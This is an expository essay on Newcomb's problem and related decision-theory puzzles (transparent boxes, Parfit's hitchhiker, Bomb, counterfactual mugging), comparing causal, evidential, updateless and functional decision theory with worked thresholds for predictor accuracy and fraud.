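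Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, also deny that the problem has a right answer. They argue that its circumstances generate a regress, so nobody can set it up. Burgess, in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, defends the problem's legitimacy against them and Slezak. Neal's example seems to show that the problem is legitimate when the predictor is fallible, because his predictor never has to represent the player's thoughts about its forecast.

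### How much suspicion makes CDT take one box?

An honest predictor is therefore possible, but so are fraudulent ones, and an agent should divide her credence among them. In "The Causalists Get Rich" (2004), P. McKay argued that a reliable enough predictor should undermine your belief that your choice has no influence, since you might come to suspect some very clever cheating. Causal decision theorists who suspect this can get rich too. Slezak objects that McKay isn't free to change the story. But when an agent has to learn how the predictor works, no stipulation rules out cheating.

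A worked example shows how little suspicion CDT needs. Let t be your credence that your choice really affects the box, so that it ends up full if you take one box and empty if you take both. If your choice has no effect, let the box be full with probability p. Then CDT gives:

- one-boxing: tM + (1 − t)pM
- two-boxing: K + (1 − t)pM

The terms containing p cancel, and CDT recommends one box when

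t > K/M

With the standard prizes this is 0.001, and with Mackie's smaller prize it is 0.1.

Suppose you consider just two explanations. You give one chance in a million to a trickster who never fails, and the rest to an honest predictor that is right 90% of the time. Each success multiplies the odds of trickery by 1/0.9. To bring t to 0.001, the odds have to grow by a factor of 1,001. They grow by a factor of about 942 after 65 straight successes and about 1,047 after 66, so CDT switches to one box at the 66th success. A single failure would rule out this trickster and send CDT back to two boxes.

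The number depends heavily on how good you think an honest predictor could be:

| Alternative to the trickster | Straight successes before CDT takes one box |
|---|---|
| Honest, 90% accurate | 66 |
| Honest, 99% accurate | 688 |
| Honest, accuracy unknown (uniform prior) | 1,001 |
| Honest, never wrong | No number is enough |
| Honest, but players toss a coin after the forecast | 10 |

The test in the last row, choosing by coin flip, is the most useful. An honest predictor that can't foresee the coin will be right half the time, while one that cheats with a trapdoor will be just as accurate as in ordinary games. Ten games decided by coin can therefore give better evidence of whether the predictor is cheating than hundreds of ordinary ones. Nozick's original story rules out this test because the predictor leaves the box empty if you randomise, as Craig (1987) recounts in *Divine Foreknowledge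 and Newcomb's Paradox*.

CDT's switch to one-boxing agrees with one-boxers' choice but not with their reason for it. After 66 successes, one-boxing is worth only $46 more than two-boxing under CDT, but about $799,000 more under EDT. If a friend guarded the box from the moment the predictor sealed it, t would fall and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes, while EDT's figure would hardly change. The switch still weakens the taunt about riches, because a follower of CDT who met an astonishing predictor in real life might well take one box and leave with a million dollars.

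*Newcomb's Problem as an Epistemic Rorschach Test*, a forum post, goes further and presents the whole dispute as a disagreement of this kind. In the post, the two-boxer regards the predictor as a very good psychologist in an ordinary world, while the one-boxer takes the record as evidence that the world has different rules. That may well explain why some people disagree, but it can't be the whole dispute, because EDT recommends one box even when t is zero.

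### Influence on the past

The credence t also has to cover stranger kinds of influence than trapdoors, such as influence backwards in time. Nozick excluded this from his discussion, but he accepted that if the predictor sees the future, "there is no problem" and you take one box. Leslie agrees that there would be no paradox if we knew that one-boxing caused the earlier forecast.

Craig recommends taking only one box when the predictor is a God who foreknows your choice, but denies that this involves backward causation. He argues that God believes all the truths about the future, and that the relation between a truth and the event that makes it true is semantic, not causal. If you took both boxes, God would have believed that you would, and the opaque box would be empty. Whether CDT also recommends one-boxing depends on how it is formulated. Stalnaker's proposal used the probability that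 a state would obtain if you acted, so anyone who accepts Craig's conditionals can use it to justify one-boxing. Lewis's version counts only causal dependence, which Craig says is absent.

This raises the question of what counts as evidence of influence. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, address it with a case from the philosopher Michael Dummett (1954). Dummett imagines finding that an envelope never contains a bill if he says "Click!" before opening it. He keeps this up for months and can find no ordinary explanation. He thinks it would then be rational to say "Click!" so that the letter would not be a bill. Price and Liu add a cost of tuppence for each "Click!", which makes this a Newcomb problem. Whatever is in the envelope, Dummett would save tuppence by keeping quiet.

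If saying "Click!" brings it about that nobody sent a bill, CDT also recommends paying. A causal decision theorist who refuses to pay has to explain why this isn't causation. If she says that causes can't come after their effects, Price and Liu ask why a rule for rational action should respect that restriction. If she defines causes as whatever it is rational to use as means, she has to know what is rational before she can apply CDT, so she can't use it to settle disputed cases.

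The coin test gives her a partial answer. She can say "Click!" only when a coin lands heads and see whether bills still arrive only on tails. If they do, she has a reason, independent of the order of events, to believe her choices influence the bills, and she can pay her tuppence. If the pattern disappears, her choices and the bills probably had a common source. But Price and Liu expect their challenge to work against any criterion she proposes. Here the challenge would be a correlation that holds when people deliberate and vanishes when they toss coins. An honest psychologist produces that same pattern, so the argument returns to the original dispute between EDT and CDT.

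### How much fraud will EDT tolerate?

A predictor can also lie about having put any money in the box. This makes no difference to CDT, which recommends both boxes anyway. For EDT, let d be your credence that the box is empty whatever you do, and suppose that otherwise you face an honest predictor of accuracy R. One-boxing is worth (1 − d)RM and two-boxing K + (1 − d)(1 − R)M. EDT recommends one box when

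d < 1 − K/((2R − 1)M)

At R = 0.9 this limit is 0.99875, so you would give up $1,000 for a slightly better than 1 in 800 chance that the offer is genuine. At R = 0.6 the limit is 0.995. With Mackie's $10,000 prize and R = 0.9, it drops to 0.875.

The same limit applies to a box that is always full, since EDT's verdict depends only on how strongly the contents correlate with the choice. EDT therefore still recommends one-boxing to someone facing Neal's predictor, which is 77% accurate, unless she thinks more than 99.8% of such games are fakes staged to collect data. A predictor that secretly rewards two-boxing would weaken the case for one-boxing more, because credence in it offsets credence in the honest one.

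A liar can exploit such a high tolerance for fraud by promising a larger prize, since he never has to pay it. If the predictor at R = 0.9 promises a billion dollars, a one in 800,000 chance that the offer is genuine is enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. An agent can protect herself by trusting large promises less. If her credence that the offer is genuine falls at least in proportion to the sum promised, the liar gains nothing by promising more.

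### Selected and staged records

A fraudulent predictor can tamper with its record as well as the box, most simply by hiding its failures. If it tosses a coin for each forecast, plays 132 games and publishes only its successes, it will show about 66 correct forecasts and no failures. Picking one lucky predictor out of many is much less effective. Among 1,024 coin-tossers, you would expect one to get ten forecasts right in a row, but you would need about 70 billion billion to expect a run of 66. A long flawless record therefore can't plausibly be the luck of one predictor among many, though it can easily be a selection of games.

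An organiser who hires actors can produce a record of any length. More successes can't count against staging, because a staged record would contain only successes. In another worked example, you give 1% credence to a staged record with an empty box, and 99% to an honest predictor that is right 90% of the time. After 44 straight successes, staging is the more likely explanation. After 108, d exceeds 0.99875 and EDT recommends taking both boxes. This happens so soon only because you ruled out more accurate honest predictors from the start. If you spread the 99% evenly over every accuracy the honest predictor might have, EDT recommends both boxes only after about 99,000 successes.

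Staging also undoes the earlier result that 66 successes are enough for CDT to recommend taking one box, because that result assumed the trapdoor was the only possible fraud. Suppose you keep the prior of one in a million for the trickster with the trapdoor, but add a 1% prior for a staged record. Both explanations predict every success, so the record never changes the ratio between them, and staging stays 10,000 times as likely as the trapdoor. However many successes you see, t can't rise above about 0.0001, and CDT never recommends taking one box.

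Better evidence comes from tests that each fraud would fail:

- If the predictor has to deposit a sealed forecast with a third party before every game, it can't quietly drop its failures.
- Actors can't explain successes with players you picked yourself. A friend who took one box and banked the million refutes the always-empty box at a stroke.
- If the opaque box has a glass back, someone standing behind it would notice if the money disappeared after the choice.

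A few errors in the predictor's record are only mildly reassuring. They rule out a trickster who never fails, but a clever fraud would deliberately include some errors.

### A predictor with aims of its own

The frauds so far have followed fixed habits. One game-theoretic model instead makes the predictor a player that cares about being right, and leaves the agent unsure of its powers. The game has three steps:

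1. The predictor puts M or nothing in the opaque box.
2. The agent chooses without seeing the contents.
3. With probability p, by the agent's estimate, the predictor can observe her choice and change the contents.

The predictor loses something if the box turns out full for a two-boxer or empty for a one-boxer, and it has no other aims. It also leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises. Both players know p.

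Game theorists solve such a game by working backward from the last step. If the predictor gets to act at the third step, it fills the box for a one-boxer and empties it for a two-boxer, since any other move would make it wrong. The agent expects this, so if she is neutral about risk, she takes one box when p is at least K/M, the same threshold as for t under CDT. The predictor knows p, so it knows at the first step what she will do, and it fills the box only if she will take one box.

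In this equilibrium, the predictor is always right without studying anyone's psychology, whether p is high or low and whether or not it can change the contents. A newcomer therefore can't learn anything about p, the one number she needs, from a flawless record. The payoffs are also perverse. An agent who trusts the predictor not to interfere leaves with $1,000, while one who thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of interference leaves with $1 million.

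The predictor can do well without knowing each agent's estimate. If the estimates in a population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it can predict one-boxing for everyone and be right 99.9% of the time. This hit rate is uninformative because the predictor ignores the player.

Attitudes to risk split the threshold in two. Let u be the agent's utility for money, with u(0) = 0. If she thinks the predictor left the box empty at first, one-boxing means giving up a sure K for a chance p of M. She does so when p is at least

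u(K)/u(M)

If she thinks the box started out full, two-boxing means risking M for an extra K. She takes one box when p is at least

(u(M + K) − u(M)) / (u(M + K) − u(K))

Both thresholds equal K/M for a risk-neutral agent. For a risk-averse agent whose utility is the square root of the money, they are about 0.032 and 0.0005. Between those values, she takes only the opaque box if she expects it to be full and takes both boxes if she expects it to be empty, and the predictor is right either way. Both outcomes meet the conditions for an equilibrium, although the model's published solution lists only the one-boxing outcome.

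A risk-seeking agent is harder to predict. If her utility is the square of the money, the thresholds are one in a million and about 0.002. When the probability of a late change is between them, she would gamble the $1,000 on a late change if the box is empty, and gamble the million for an extra $1,000 if it is full. So whatever the predictor does at the first step, she wants to make the choice that would make it wrong. The predictor could avoid errors by threatening never to pay anybody, but the threat isn't credible, because once she had taken one box, the predictor would want to fill that box.

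When agents keep their estimates of the chance of interference private, a predictor that can impose losses can also put the million in every box and threaten to penalize anyone it catches taking both. A large enough penalty makes all risk-neutral agents take one box, provided the lowest estimate among them is above zero. If that estimate is one in a million, the penalty has to be $999 million.

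## What should you do when you can already see what the predictor did?

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, you can see whether the million is in the box, but you may not know how accurate the predictor is. EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes at almost any accuracy, so this uncertainty hardly matters under either theory. UDT recommends leaving the $1,000 if the predictor is even slightly better than a coin toss.

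### What does the predictor forecast?

In the standard version, the predictor fills the large box if and only if it expects you to take only that box on seeing it full. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* explains why the condition "on seeing it full" is needed. Suppose the predictor only forecast whether you would take one box or two. If your policy is to take both boxes when the large one is full and only the large one when it is empty, every forecast will be wrong, however skilled the predictor is. With the opposite policy, every forecast will be right, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't determine whether you find the million.

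MacDermott and colleagues attribute the problem to a circular dependence. The forecast determines what you see, what you see can affect what you do, and the forecast is supposed to depend on what you do. In 2010, Meacham proposed banning policies that falsify the forecast. MacDermott and colleagues instead let the forecast depend on your policy, which stays the same whatever you see.

A predictor could forecast different parts of your policy, and the best policy changes accordingly. For a predictor that is almost always right:

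| The predictor fills the large box if it expects you to take only that box | Best policy |
|---|---|
| on seeing it full | One box if it is full, both if it is empty |
| on seeing it empty | Both if it is full, one box if it is empty |
| whatever you see | One box in either case |

If the predictor goes by what you would do on seeing an empty box, even a follower of UDT takes both boxes when she sees the million. If the box is empty, she takes only that box and leaves the $1,000, which looks even stranger than leaving $1,000 next to a million. So to work out the best policy, you need to know which choice the predictor was trying to predict, as well as how accurate it is.

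### How accurate must the predictor be?

From here on, the predictor follows the standard rule, and R is the probability that it correctly forecasts your response to a full box. Once you see the million, taking one box gets you $1,000,000 and taking both gets you $1,001,000. Neither amount depends on R, so EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes at any R below 1.

UDT compares policies before you see anything. If your policy is to take one box when the large one is full and both when it is empty, you find the million with probability R and otherwise take the $1,000. If your policy is always to take both, you get the $1,000 for certain, plus the million whenever the predictor is wrong. UDT recommends leaving the $1,000 next to a full box when

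RM + (1 − R)K > K + (1 − R)M, that is, when R > M/(2M − K)

With the standard prizes, the threshold is about 0.50025, slightly lower than the 0.5005 for opaque boxes, because you give up the $1,000 only when you can see the million.

This difference matters more when the predictor rarely fills the box for anybody. Let *a* be the probability of a full box if you are disposed to take one box on seeing it full, and *b* the probability if you are disposed to take both. UDT's condition for taking one box becomes *a*(M − K) > *b*M, so the ratio of *a* to *b* must be above about 1.001, whereas with opaque boxes the condition depended on the gap between *a* and *b*. If *a* is 0.0015 and *b* is 0.001, UDT recommends taking both boxes when the large one is opaque, but one box when it is transparent and full.

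At R = 0.99, 1,000 followers of each kind of theory would on average do as follows:

| | See a full box | See an empty box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of EDT or CDT | 10 people, $1,001,000 each | 990 people, $1,000 each | $11,000 |
| Followers of UDT | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,000 each | $990,010 |

Among players who see a full box, followers of EDT and CDT leave with $1,000 more than players who take only that box. Their average across all games is far lower because so few of them see a full box. The brain-scan example had a similar pattern, but nobody there knew which group she was in, so evidentialists had a reason to use the pooled average. Here every player can see which group she is in, so EDT agrees with CDT.

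MacDermott and colleagues point out that followers of both EDT and CDT would, if they could, commit in advance to taking only one box when they see that it is full. At 99% accuracy, this commitment raises their expected winnings by $979,010. They also show that one-boxing here doesn't require FDT's unusual notion of dependence. Versions of EDT and CDT that choose a policy without conditioning on what the agent sees also recommend taking one box, while a version of FDT that does condition on it recommends taking both boxes.

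CDT's recommendation depends heavily on when you choose your policy. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the example of a predictor that reads your DNA at birth. Any policy you choose after that can't affect the prediction, so CDT recommends two-boxing.

### When the predictor is nearly perfect

At R = 1, taking both boxes after seeing the million has probability zero, so its value in EDT is undefined on the usual definition of conditional probability. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every act a nonzero probability. Yudkowsky and Soares let EDT ignore acts with probability zero, which leaves one-boxing as the only option. Wolfgang Schwarz objects to this treatment in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He notes that many people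 deny that the value is undefined, and he sees no reason to rank an undefined value below every number. An agent who learns R from a record never reaches R = 1, so she doesn't need to settle this question.

She does have to consider whether her eyes are reliable. Arbital describes a follower of EDT who imagines taking both boxes and concludes that the predictor would have made its first mistake, not that the box would turn out to be empty. Which conclusion is more reasonable depends on two error rates. In a worked example, let e be the predictor's error rate and δ the probability that an empty box would look full to you. If both are small and you take both boxes, the million is really there with probability of about e/(e + δ). If you take one box, it is almost certainly there. EDT therefore recommends one box when

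δ/(e + δ) > K/M

With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT recommends one box if δ is above about 1 in 100,000, and counting the banknotes should bring it below that. With a predictor that errs once in a billion forecasts, EDT recommends both boxes only if δ is below one in a trillion, and nobody can be that sure of her senses. For a real agent, then, EDT switches to one box at some value of R below 1. CDT still recommends both, because its probability that the box is full doesn't depend on which act you are evaluating.

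### What a record of transparent games leaves out

Arbital's predictor counts as right in a couple of dozen games because everyone who saw a full box took only that box. Some players who saw an empty box were indignant, but nobody can check what they would have done if it had been full. A record of games with transparent boxes therefore tests only the predictor's forecasts of one-boxing.

A predictor with no skill can produce a perfect record of this kind. Suppose 1,000 people would each take only one box if they saw the million in it, and the predictor tosses a coin to make each forecast. About 500 find the million and take only that box, so every forecast that anyone can check is right. Yet *a* and *b* are both one half, and UDT recommends taking both boxes. To measure *a* and *b*, an experimenter would have to record each forecast and then fill the box for some randomly chosen players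 regardless of the forecast.

You can also use a visible forecast to learn about anything your choice depends on. In a strategy that Arbital credits to Yudkowsky and Jack LaSota, you resolve to take one box if and only if the S&P 500 rises that day. If the large box is full in the morning, you buy options that pay off when the index goes up. This works only if the predictor can foresee the stock market. A good psychologist can't, so the box's contents would match the index's movement only about as often as chance, and your losses on the options would be evidence about how the predictor works.

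### Parfit's hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker faces the same kind of choice. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to town if you will pay her $1,000 once you get there. She can't enforce the deal, but she is good at telling whether people mean what they say. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she detects lies with 99% accuracy, and being left behind is as bad as losing $1,000,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) likens arriving in town to seeing both boxes full.

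In town, paying costs $1,000 and gains you nothing, so EDT and CDT recommend refusing. To compare policies, let c be the fare, L the loss from being left behind, and R the probability that the driver reads you correctly. Someone who would pay loses Rc + (1 − R)L on average. Someone who would refuse loses RL, since she gets a free ride whenever the driver misreads her. UDT recommends paying when

R > L/(2L − c)

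The formula is the same as before, so a driver who is right 50.03% of the time is accurate enough for a $1,000 fare. She has to be right two times in three if the fare is $500,000, and ten times in eleven if it is $900,000.

Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer differently because of how the stories are told, since refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. Schwarz says he would design an agent for a world like ours to follow CDT and care what happens to others. If such an agent minds cheating the driver more than losing $1,000, paying is the right choice under CDT, and a perceptive driver will pick her up. Schwarz accepts that she would still take both transparent boxes, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

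### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill devised a case in which you lose far more than $1,000 by following the best policy. You face two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you and put the bomb in the left box if and only if it expected you to take the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion forecasts, and it left a note saying it expected you to take the right box. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will learn from your choice.

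EDT and CDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the left box and burning to death, because people disposed to take that box even when they see a bomb in it almost never find one there.

MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated person saw a bomb. If she saw an empty left box, she would have taken it, whatever she would have done on seeing a bomb. In that case a bomb appears only when the predictor errs, your policy for bombs doesn't affect the forecast, and UDT also recommends the right box. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing the bomb. The rest of this discussion assumes that version, and that you know you aren't the simulation.

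A worked example gives the accuracy that the policy of taking the left box requires. Let D be the loss from dying, in dollars, and e the predictor's error rate. If you are disposed to take the left box despite the bomb, you die whenever the predictor errs, which costs eD on average. If you are disposed to take the right box, you pay $100 whenever the predictor is right, and otherwise find no bomb and take the left box for free. The first policy is cheaper when

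eD < (1 − e) × $100, that is, when e < 100/(D + 100)

If death counts as a loss of $10 million, the error rate has to be below about 1 in 100,000. Under the rule of succession, which assumes a uniform prior, you would need a record of about 100,000 forecasts without an error. You would need about ten million such forecasts if death counts as a loss of $1 billion. If no sum could compensate you for dying, no record would be long enough.

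No feasible record could establish MacAskill's stipulated error rate. Doing so in this way would take about a trillion trillion flawless trials, which would last some 32 million years at a billion trials a second. The trials would also have to involve people who would take the left box despite the bomb, because the rate that matters is how often the predictor errs about them. When it is right about such people, they find no bomb, and nobody sees what they would have done with one. The only successes anyone can check are about people who saw a bomb and paid $100.

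You could instead trust the predictor because you understand how it works. A faithful simulation might be very reliable. But your confidence in the predictor can't exceed your confidence that the simulation was faithful, the machinery worked and the predictor followed its own rule.

### Is the bomb evidence against the predictor?

Suppose you give one chance in a billion to a different story, in which whoever prepared the boxes plants a bomb regardless of any forecast. If you are the sort of person who takes the left box, a reliable predictor would show you a bomb once in a trillion trillion cases, while the bomber would always show you one. Once you see a bomb, you should therefore consider the bomber about a million billion times as likely as an error by the predictor. If you are the sort of person who pays the $100, you would expect a bomb under either story, so seeing one doesn't favor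 either.

This doesn't change UDT's recommendation, because UDT ranks policies by the prior. Let q be the prior probability of the bomber. When the predictor's own error rate is negligible, taking the left box is the better policy if

q < 100/D

With D at $10 million, the limit is 1 in 100,000. At one in a billion, the risk of meeting the bomber costs about a cent, while the policy saves $100. UDT therefore still recommends the left box, even though someone who follows the advice will by then be practically certain that the bomb would have been there whatever her policy.

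At more realistic priors the recommendation reverses. One in 100,000 is a very low probability to assign to a note beside a bomb being a lie. One commenter on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* would accept no evidence for the stipulated error rate, and would suspect a bomb in the right box too. A follower of UDT with similar doubts about the note would take the right box, like everyone else. Bomb is therefore a weak objection to how she would behave in practice, but it remains an objection to the theory, because UDT would recommend burning if her prior confidence were as high as the story requires.

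### Should we judge acts or policies?

MacAskill thinks that any plausible decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you know what state the world is in and what each act would give you, you should choose the act that gives you the most. Taking the left box violates this principle, but so do leaving $1,000 next to a full box and paying the driver once you are in town. Anyone who thinks that self-interest alone makes it rational to pay the driver has already rejected the principle.

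Schwarz has the same complaint about a case in which you can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. FDT recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to leave people who refuse alone. Schwarz calls this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He also doubts that followers of FDT do better, since a follower of CDT would do at least as well in every situation they might face, such as standing in front of a full box. Followers of FDT may often do better across a lifetime, depending on the environment.

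*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* answers that people who would take the left box almost never meet the bomb. It quotes a comment that compares MacAskill's argument to mocking the passengers of a crashed plane for having boarded it. The comparison is only partly fair, because the passengers decided before they knew about the crash, whereas the person facing the bomb knows about it and can still avoid it by paying $100. A defender of FDT would say that this person is really choosing between policies, and can't keep the benefits of one while planning to switch to the other when the bomb appears.

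A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the situations in which CDT does better are the improbable ones. Schwarz agreed that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average. He still prefers to compare theories problem by problem, regardless of how each problem came about, but admits he can't prove this is the better test. In the table of 1,000 players, he compares people within a column, while defenders of FDT compare the averages. More evidence about the predictor would change the numbers in the table, but it wouldn't show which comparison to use.

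MacAskill argues that the two sides are evaluating different things. EDT and CDT are theories of which acts are right, while arguments for FDT usually show which decision procedure it would be best to have. The best procedure depends on the world you live in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, it would be better to have a different one. Defenders of FDT reply that a fair problem doesn't punish people just for the theory they follow, but MacAskill objects that nobody has defined fairness precisely.

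Abram Demski, a defender of this family of theories, proposes a more exact standard, expected utility calculated from the decision problem's prior. MacAskill gives a counterexample in which you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Avocado looks best by your prior, yet you should obviously choose hummus. Demski replies that a policy can respond to what you learn. Even by the prior, "choose whichever I turn out to like" is better than "choose avocado". Ranking policies by the prior therefore conflicts with ordinary learning only when your response to an observation affects more than what happens once you have made that observation. Your response may also affect how likely you were to make the observation, as in Bomb, or what you would have received after a different one, as in counterfactual mugging.

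Demski also thinks that a decision problem should include an account of how agents come to face it. In Bomb, this account gives the probability of a bomb under each policy, and taking the left box is then the better policy. His standard is coherent, and it explains why FDT's defenders aren't troubled by the case. But someone who can see the bomb may reasonably ask why she should give weight to possibilities she knows didn't happen.

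FDT faces a further difficulty because it requires you to consider what would follow if FDT gave different advice, not just if you had a different disposition. In Schwarz's example, you know that having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you would probably not exist. You would rather exist, even miserably, so FDT recommends having children. Followers of CDT in the same position don't have children, and they lead much better lives.

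The dispute continues. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended FDT in a leading philosophy journal, partly with a case where they think CDT's dominance reasoning rejects the best act. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* concedes that FDT may be poorly defined but argues that well-defined variants can do what it was meant to do. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* keeps FDT's recommendations but justifies them differently, treating leaving the $1,000 behind as a way of cooperating with your past self, much like keeping a promise, rather than as a consequence of what makes an act rational.

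MacAskill's alternative, global CDT, applies CDT separately to acts, dispositions and anything else we evaluate. It can recommend becoming a person who pays drivers even though the payment itself is irrational under the theory. Likewise, in Bomb, if you could choose your disposition before the forecast and really knew that the predictor erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, global CDT would recommend being someone who takes the left box. It would disagree with FDT only if the bomb appeared, when it would recommend against taking that box.

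## Should you pay a predictor you had no reason to expect?

In Newcomb's problem, a player who takes only the full box gives up $1,000 but still goes home with $1 million. In counterfactual mugging, Omega asks you for $100 after you have lost a coin toss, and paying gets you nothing. If you had won, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after losing. You had never heard of the game before the toss, so you had no chance to commit to paying.

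Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) assumes that Omega is honest. It also rules out an appeal to parallel worlds by assuming that, even if quantum mechanics produces many of them, the coin lands the same way in nearly all, so almost no other version of you collects the prize.

### Why UDT recommends paying

By the prior, you have an even chance of winning the toss, so a policy of paying is worth

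½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

UDT recommends paying because a policy of paying has a higher expected value than a policy of refusing, which is worth nothing. Followers of EDT and CDT take into account that they have already lost, so they refuse no matter how accurate or honest Omega is.

Omega doesn't have to be a perfect predictor. Let R be the probability that it correctly forecasts your response to losing. If you would pay, you collect the prize after a win with probability R, and if you would refuse, with probability 1 − R. UDT recommends paying when

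R > 1/2 + $100/(2 × $10,000) = 0.505

This is EDT's threshold for Newcomb's problem with the $100 in place of K and the $10,000 in place of M.

A record of past games may not show whether Omega passes. Suppose 60% of losers pay and 60% of winners get the prize. Omega may have correctly predicted what every winner would have done, or it may have given the prize to a random 60% of them. Nobody asked the winners for $100, so an observer would need some other way to find out which of them would have paid.

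The same reasoning can apply without a superhuman predictor. In a card game from *Embedded Agency* (2019), Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. Showing a low card saves her money in that game, but if she always does so, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she has one. That policy costs her 50 cents a game on average, while never showing a card costs 25 cents. Under the better policy, she gives up 25 cents when her card is low, for the sake of games in which it would have been high. *Embedded Agency* treats this game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

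### What if the stranger is lying?

Suppose now that Omega may not be honest. Anyone can walk up to you, announce that you have lost a coin toss and ask for $100. Let h be the prior probability that the stranger is honest, and suppose that a liar always announces a loss and keeps whatever you give him. A policy of paying is then worth $4,950h − $100(1 − h), which is positive when

h > 100/5,050, or about 2%

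An honest Omega asks only people who lost the coin toss to pay, while a liar asks everyone, so the request is some evidence of fraud. An agent who starts with a 2% credence that the stranger is honest will drop to about 1% after being asked. UDT doesn't use this updated figure, but the figure makes the threshold easy to remember, since 1% is the ratio of the payment to the prize.

A follower of UDT can still use evidence about honesty, because her policy can depend on what she sees. She might pay only strangers who can prove they have paid earlier winners. If an honest Omega can always supply the proof and only one liar in a hundred can fake it, this policy is worth adopting whenever h is above about 0.02%.

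She needs some protection of this kind if other people can find out her policy. An honest Omega is worth $4,950 to her and each liar costs her $100, so she loses money on average if her reputation brings her fifty liars for every honest Omega. The probability of meeting a liar then depends on her policy, because someone who refuses everybody won't attract liars. Under UDT, she would count the liars that a policy of paying attracts.

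Higher stakes make the story harder to believe. When commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* changed Omega's demand from $100 to killing fifteen people, one answered that you would more likely have gone insane than received such an offer from Omega. Another replied that you might as well conclude this as soon as you meet Omega. Both remarks are reasonable, but madness affects the calculation in the same way as fraud. If Omega asks for $100, the story needs only a 1% chance of being true to justify paying.

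### A predictor that rewards refusal

Another comment on Nesov's post introduced No-mega (Nomega in later discussions), a predictor as honest as Omega. It asks you for nothing, works out whether you would have paid Omega after losing the toss, and gives you $10,000 if you would have refused.

Let p be Nomega's share of the combined prior probability of the two predictors. A policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000p. Paying is the better policy when

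p < 4,950/14,950, or about 0.33

The commenter who first solved this problem used a loss of $1,000 and got a limit of 9/29, or about 0.31. The size of the loss matters little. Even if paying Omega cost nothing, the limit would be only 1/3, because Nomega rewards refusers every time and Omega rewards payers only when they win.

If the two predictors are equally probable, the calculation goes as follows:

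| | Prior probability | Policy of paying | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, and you win | 0.25 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, and you lose | 0.25 | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 0.50 | $0 | $10,000 |
| Average | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

UDT therefore recommends refusing. If Nomega also tossed a coin and paid only after a win, refusing would be worth $2,500, still slightly more than paying.

By the time Omega asks for the money, you may be certain that you are not dealing with Nomega. This doesn't change UDT's recommendation, because Nomega pays according to what you would do if Omega asked for money. Your choice therefore affects what you receive in the world where Nomega came instead, just as it does in the world where you won the toss. UDT gives weight to both worlds, even though you know you are in neither.

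A follower of UDT can therefore use what she learns about a predictor to guard against liars, by refusing to pay strangers who fail a test of honesty. But learning doesn't help her with Nomega, the opposite predictor. Even if Omega proved to her that Nomega doesn't exist, her prior would still include it, and she would still count its $10,000 when deciding whether to pay.

### Can she ignore Nomega?

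Many readers feel that Nomega is a cheat. Anybody can invent an opposite predictor for any problem, such as one that gives $50,000 to people who would pay Omega, or one that rewards people who would take both of Newcomb's boxes. If such predictors are allowed, UDT gives no definite recommendation for any problem. A commenter on *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* concludes that thought experiments exist to test particular features of a theory, so if opposite predictors interfere, you should change the story to exclude them. This is a fair defence of Nesov's example, but it doesn't help someone who meets a real stranger, because nobody has told her which predictors to exclude.

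She can set aside most of the strange beings in her prior without any extra assumption. Suppose she thinks it 75% likely that she will see a sign telling her to press a red button for $5, and 25% likely that the sign will tell her to press a green one. She sees the green sign. The red-sign worlds still have three times the weight in her prior, but what she does after seeing a green sign has no effect on them, so UDT recommends pressing green. Similarly, when she meets Omega, her prior doesn't change, but her choice affects only worlds where Omega asks her for money and worlds where somebody reacts to what she would do if it asked. She can therefore ignore any being that never considers what she would do, but she can't ignore Nomega, because its payment depends on what she would do.

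Perhaps the remaining predictors cancel out. For every predictor that rewards people who would refuse to pay Omega, you can describe another that rewards people who would pay, and you may have no reason to think either more likely. Omega itself seems to have no such counterpart. A predictor that looked and talked like Omega but followed the reverse rule would be lying, and in the story Omega is honest.

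However, the predictors that reward paying and those that reward refusal have to cancel out almost exactly. Suppose that each of these other predictors gives $10,000, and that together they have a thousand times Omega's prior probability. Paying is then the better policy only if those that reward refusal make up less than about 50.02% of that combined probability. An agent who has no idea which kind is more common can hardly claim such a precise estimate, although the principle of indifference would give her exactly half.

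A prior that favours simple hypotheses would break the tie. Solomonoff's prior, a formal version of Occam's razor, roughly halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit needed to describe it. A description of Nomega will be longer than one of Omega because it has to include both Omega's offer and Nomega's response to it. One extra bit makes Nomega half as probable as Omega, which puts p at 1/3, slightly too high for paying to be the better policy, but two extra bits lower p enough. If the description needs a hundred extra bits, Nomega is about 10³⁰ times less probable than Omega, and she can ignore it.

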